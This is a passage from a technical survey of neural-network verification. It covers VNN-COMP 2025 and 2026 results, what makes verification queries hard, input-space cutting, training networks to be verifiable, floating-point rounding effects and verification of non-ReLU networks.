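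They describe the search as complete because it eventually releases every neuron. As printed, however, the algorithm stops just before the check in which all neurons are free. Their experiments also limited the time for each check. The technique can therefore find crossings, but proving that there are none still requires one of the other methods.

| Method | What a result proves | What it leaves open |
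|---|---|---|
| Interval, linear or triangle bounds | the boundary does not enter the set | everything, if the bounds are too loose |
| Branch and bound on neurons | either answer to the query | nothing, given enough time |
| Inner approximation | every input inside it has the class | inputs outside it |
| Outer approximation | every input outside it lacks the class | inputs inside it |
| CountingProVe | limits on the share of violations, with a stated probability | where the violations are |
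| Fixed neurons | a genuine input beyond the boundary | whether there is one, if the search finds nothing |

Bounds give a lower limit on the distance to the boundary and fixing neurons gives an upper limit, so the two methods work well together. Interval arithmetic proves that no input within 0.125 of (0.5, 0.4) in each coordinate has a positive score. If we fix neuron 1 as inactive and neuron 2 as active, a linear program finds the boundary point (0.2, 0.7), at a distance of 0.3. The triangle relaxation raises the lower limit to 0.2, and fixing the neurons in the opposite states lowers the upper limit to 0.2, so two linear programs determine the distance exactly without any splits.

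## How large a network can exact tools handle?

The best verifiers can prove that an image classifier with 138 million parameters gives the same label to every image close to some photographs, yet they fail to decide some queries about much smaller networks. The most systematic evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, whose organisers run every tool on the same queries.

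### The competition

A benchmark in the competition is a set of related queries, such as whether a network is robust around each of 200 photographs. Benchmarks that get votes from at least half of the participants form the regular track, and the others form an extended track. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew, and there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The July 2026 round was larger, with 13 tools from 11 teams and 3,618 queries in 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks.

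Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. A tool in the regular track therefore usually has between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per query. Each team chooses one of three rented machines that cost the same. Two have a graphics processor (GPU), and the third has 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

α,β-CROWN won both rounds. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck came second with 92 per cent and no penalties for wrong results. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved 79 and 78 per cent.

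Many of the queries are easy. One entrant, SuperSimple, solved 46 per cent of the queries only by running an attack and then computing linear bounds, without any case splits. The table shows six benchmarks that differ widely in size and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input set of a query | Time per query | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | ring of states around the target | about 27 s | 100% | no result |
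| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of positions and speeds | 116 s | 100% | 98% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | each pixel ± 1/255 | 100 s | 62% | 32% |
| Traffic signs, binarised weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | radius from 1 to 15 | 480 s | 80% | no result |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | box around one image | 100 s | 80% | 69% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all of them | about 20 min | 100% | 83% |

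These percentages depend heavily on how the proposers selected the queries, as Ladner and colleagues make clear. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack succeeded. The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 queries, and some of them change a single pixel, so α,β-CROWN's perfect score on it doesn't mean the tool could verify VGG16 around most photographs at a useful radius.

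ACAS Xu shows progress more clearly because its networks and properties have stayed the same since 2017. Reluplex ran for 110 hours on the property about distant, slow intruders and still timed out on four networks. In 2026, PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks in less than three seconds each. Newer hardware accounts for only part of the difference.

### SMT solvers and graphics processors

NeuralSAT was the only ranked tool in either year built on DPLL(T), the scheme behind SMT solvers. Marabou appears in neither ranking. Like α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT computes bounds on a GPU, so comparing the two mainly tests the search around those bounds. In the 2026 regular track, NeuralSAT produced 1,639 proofs and α,β-CROWN produced 1,982. Both solved every problem in a benchmark of networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, NeuralSAT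 solved 68 per cent of the problems and α,β-CROWN solved 88.5 per cent.

The gap should not be attributed entirely to the SMT approach. NeuralSAT's developers don't tune it for each benchmark, and the two competition reports list the same version of its code for both years. Without the 94 penalties it received in 2026, it would have finished third instead of fourth. A tool can be penalised for a false proof, or for a counterexample that is missing or fails the organisers' check.

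Hardware seems to matter more than a tool's family. The eight highest-ranked tools in 2026 all ran on a machine with a GPU. Propagating bounds through a network is mostly matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process thousands of subproblems at once. The simplex method gains much less because each pivot depends on the previous ones.

Tools that solve similar numbers of queries often solve different ones. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other missed. In 2026, NNV proved 93 CIFAR-100 properties and found 12 counterexamples, while PyRAT proved 88 and found 31. Running two such tools side by side could therefore solve many more queries than running either alone. A user of α,β-CROWN would gain less from adding a second tool, since it had the best score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks,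 though Vibecheck found a counterexample on TinyImageNet that α,β-CROWN missed.

### What makes a query hard

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of whether an exact tool can handle a network. PyRAT solved 15 of the 18 queries about VGG16, but only 8 of the 80 about a drone controller with 275 parameters, and none of those 8 results was a proof. The controller's shorter time limit explains some of the difference. But PyRAT also easily handled another benchmark of two-input networks with up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero.

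The number of unstable neurons is more informative, because a verifier may have to split on each of them. A benchmark called Relusplitter is built on this. Its program takes an existing query and rewrites the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The worked example shows how this is possible. In the box within 0.2 of (0.9, 0.1), z1 lies between 0.4 and 1, so neuron 1 is always active and its output is simply z1. On that box one could replace it with

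ReLU(z1 − 0.7) − ReLU(0.7 − z1) + 0.7,

which also equals z1. The boundary hasn't moved, but a query that had no unstable neurons now has two.

A larger input set usually makes more neurons unstable, which is why Reluplex slowed down sharply as its boxes grew. Tools can handle large networks when the input set is very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, they check whether a robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny fraction of a degree. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, and three tools solved 99 per cent of the benchmark.

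Bounds also loosen with depth. The folding layer 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − 1/2), used earlier to build a zigzag, maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 after one such layer, −6 to 4 after two, and −14 to 8 after three. The computed width grows from 4 to 10 to 22, while the true width stays at 1. Linear bounds also loosen, but by less per layer.

A verifier can tolerate more error when the boundary is farther from the set. If the score stays far from zero, loose bounds are good enough. This probably makes the two-input networks mentioned above easier to verify, because their proposer chose the output thresholds at random. SobolBox, which only samples and optimises and so can't really prove anything, gave the accepted answer on all 32 queries about these networks.

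The competition doesn't vary these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from its results which matters most. We can often find out by computing bounds once and checking how many neurons are unstable and how far the output bound is from zero.

### When to split inputs instead of neurons

If a first-layer neuron depends equally on all d inputs, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d). That is 10 per cent for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and the same split also narrows every other neuron's range. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image it is about 0.016 per cent, which hardly justifies doubling the number of subproblems. Splitting on a neuron at least removes that neuron's non-linearity, however many inputs there are.

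The size that matters is the number of inputs that can vary. In one benchmark, networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components have 400 to 800 inputs, but the robustness queries vary only 2 to 16 of them, so splitting inputs is an option. Other benchmarks put an image generator in front of the network, which reduces the input to a few numbers, such as the distance to a car. The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce.

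Even with two inputs, splitting along the axes can fail. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives the example of ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x), which equals the larger of x and y when both lie between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The second neuron is unstable in every box that the diagonal x = y passes through. After n halvings of x towards 1, with y still between 0 and 1, the upper bound is (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1). This is 4/3 after one halving and about 1.001 after ten, but never reaches 1.

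Their tool, DCut, cuts the input space along the diagonal instead:

1. It chooses an unstable neuron and takes the linear bounds on its input, here y − x.
2. It divides the input set where those bounds change sign. For neurons in later layers, whose lower and upper bounds differ, a third part remains in which the neuron may still be unstable.
3. It changes coordinates so that one new axis is perpendicular to the cut, and uses linear programs to find the range of each new coordinate.
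4. It propagates bounds in the new coordinates and then in the old ones, keeping the tightest bound found so far for every neuron.

In the example, one cut settles the query. Hjort and Rezine compared DCut on ACAS Xu with ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 94 per cent of cases. In one case it certified 64 subproblems as safe where ReluVal needed 33,000, and in another it certified 17,532 where ReluVal needed 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 12 per cent of cases, because it solves linear programs at every cut. Most of the queries were easy, and DCut finished nine out of ten in under ten seconds.

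The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts, because DCut also uses the tighter linear bounds of Neurify, ReluVal's successor. Hjort and Rezine suggest reserving the method for properties that depend on strong relations between inputs, as in the example. Slanted cuts could then save time on hard queries without slowing down easy ones.

### One image and the whole boundary

The success on VGG16 may seem to conflict with the failure of exact methods to list the regions of eight-input networks. Even the five-input networks in which Gaines and Bi counted millions of regions have fewer than 1,000 parameters, so VGG16 is more than 100,000 times larger.

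A local query is easier partly because most neurons keep one state throughout a small box. The verifier also doesn't need to check the remaining regions one by one. In the worked example, the box within 0.12 of (0.5, 0.4) crosses the diagonal, so it contains parts of two linear regions, but a single interval calculation shows that f is negative in both. A box with 40 unstable neurons could contain about a trillion regions, and one sufficiently tight bound would verify them all. If the classifier is robust on the box, the box contains no pieces of the decision boundary for the verifier to list.

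There is no such shortcut for listing the whole boundary. Any program must write down every piece, so it takes at least as many steps as there are pieces.

Answering a yes-or-no question about the whole input space is easier than listing the boundary. In the cersyve benchmark, tools check whether a safety certificate for a control system holds at every state within given limits. The networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 queries, given about 90 seconds for each. For image classifiers, a comparable query over all possible images would make nearly every neuron unstable.

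### Training networks to be verifiable

Two networks can have the same boundary but differ in how easy they are to verify. The worked example f computes the same function as g = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2) − 1/2. Around (0.5, 0.4), interval arithmetic proves that f stays negative up to a radius of 0.125, but proves this for g only up to about 0.067. Training can therefore favour weights that give tight bounds.

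The standard way is to compute interval bounds over a box around each training image and penalise the network if the bounds allow a wrong class. MTL-IBP, a recent method, combines this penalty with ordinary adversarial training. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with it and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. An image is certified if the network classifies it correctly throughout the box.

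| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

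These networks classify 57 to 85 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, whereas good classifiers with ordinary training get well over 90 per cent. Most of them would be unusable in a product that has to recognise objects reliably. Their training did help α,β-CROWN settle 95 per cent of the 60,000 queries. It had fewer timeouts at 8/255 than at 2/255, although the boxes are four times as wide, probably because training for larger boxes leaves fewer neurons unstable.

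The remaining timeouts can make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network robustly classifies between 66.0 and 72.6 per cent of the test images, depending on how the undecided cases turn out, and the wide network between 60.3 and 74.6 per cent. The wide network might be the more robust of the two, but its certified accuracy is lower. These figures support Kaulen's argument that verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on robust training.

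### When rounding changes the answer

The number format partly determines how far a deployed network departs from the ideal one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The order of operations also matters, since the 32-bit result is 1 if the computer subtracts first.

In an artificial case, rounding can erase a decision boundary. Suppose a program computes the worked example as 2²⁴ + h1 + h2 − 2²⁴ − 1/2, from left to right. In exact arithmetic, this still equals h1 + h2 − 1/2. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 2²⁴ are spaced 2 apart, so adding h1 or h2, which are at most 1, has no effect. The program returns −1/2 on the whole square and never predicts the positive class. An exact verifier would still correctly report that the ideal network has a boundary. Ordinary training doesn't produce such weights,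 but someone who wanted to deceive a verifier could add them deliberately.

The problem has also arisen in the competition without any deception. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the round twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of CORA results counted as wrong rose from 2 to 20, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

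A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To account for rounding errors in the deployed network as well, it has to analyse the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines whether general software verifiers can do this. They can detect, for instance, that the activation function SoftSign, which never decreases in exact arithmetic, sometimes does in its 32-bit version. But they don't scale to large networks, so for now users can verify the actual code only for small networks and have to rely on proofs about idealised versions of large ones.

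### Beyond plain ReLU networks

A finite number of case splits can make a ReLU network linear in each case, but this is not true of a sigmoid, a sine or the attention mechanism of a transformer. A verifier can still divide the range of such a function and bound each part more tightly, but it may never decide a query that is very close to the boundary.

α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 queries about neural networks that contain sines, cosines and sigmoids and are used for electrical grids. It also solved 66 of 72 queries about a version of the object detector YOLO with its main component replaced by a much smaller one.

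Transformers are harder to verify. The two in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their proposers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A newer tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so wrong reports of "robust" would probably go undetected, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

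Networks with binarised weights, which are attractive for cheap hardware, were even harder to verify. Their activations jump between −1 and 1 instead of changing gradually. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples among 45 queries, and no tool proved any property.

In the language benchmark, safeNLP, the verifier examines only a small ReLU classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into numbers and is not verified. For each query, the verifier must determine whether the classifier correctly classifies every point in a box around several rewordings of one sentence, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. The two best tools settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample is a point in the box that need not correspond to any real sentence. A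 proof covers a new rewording only if Sentence-BERT places it inside the box, which the proof does not guarantee.
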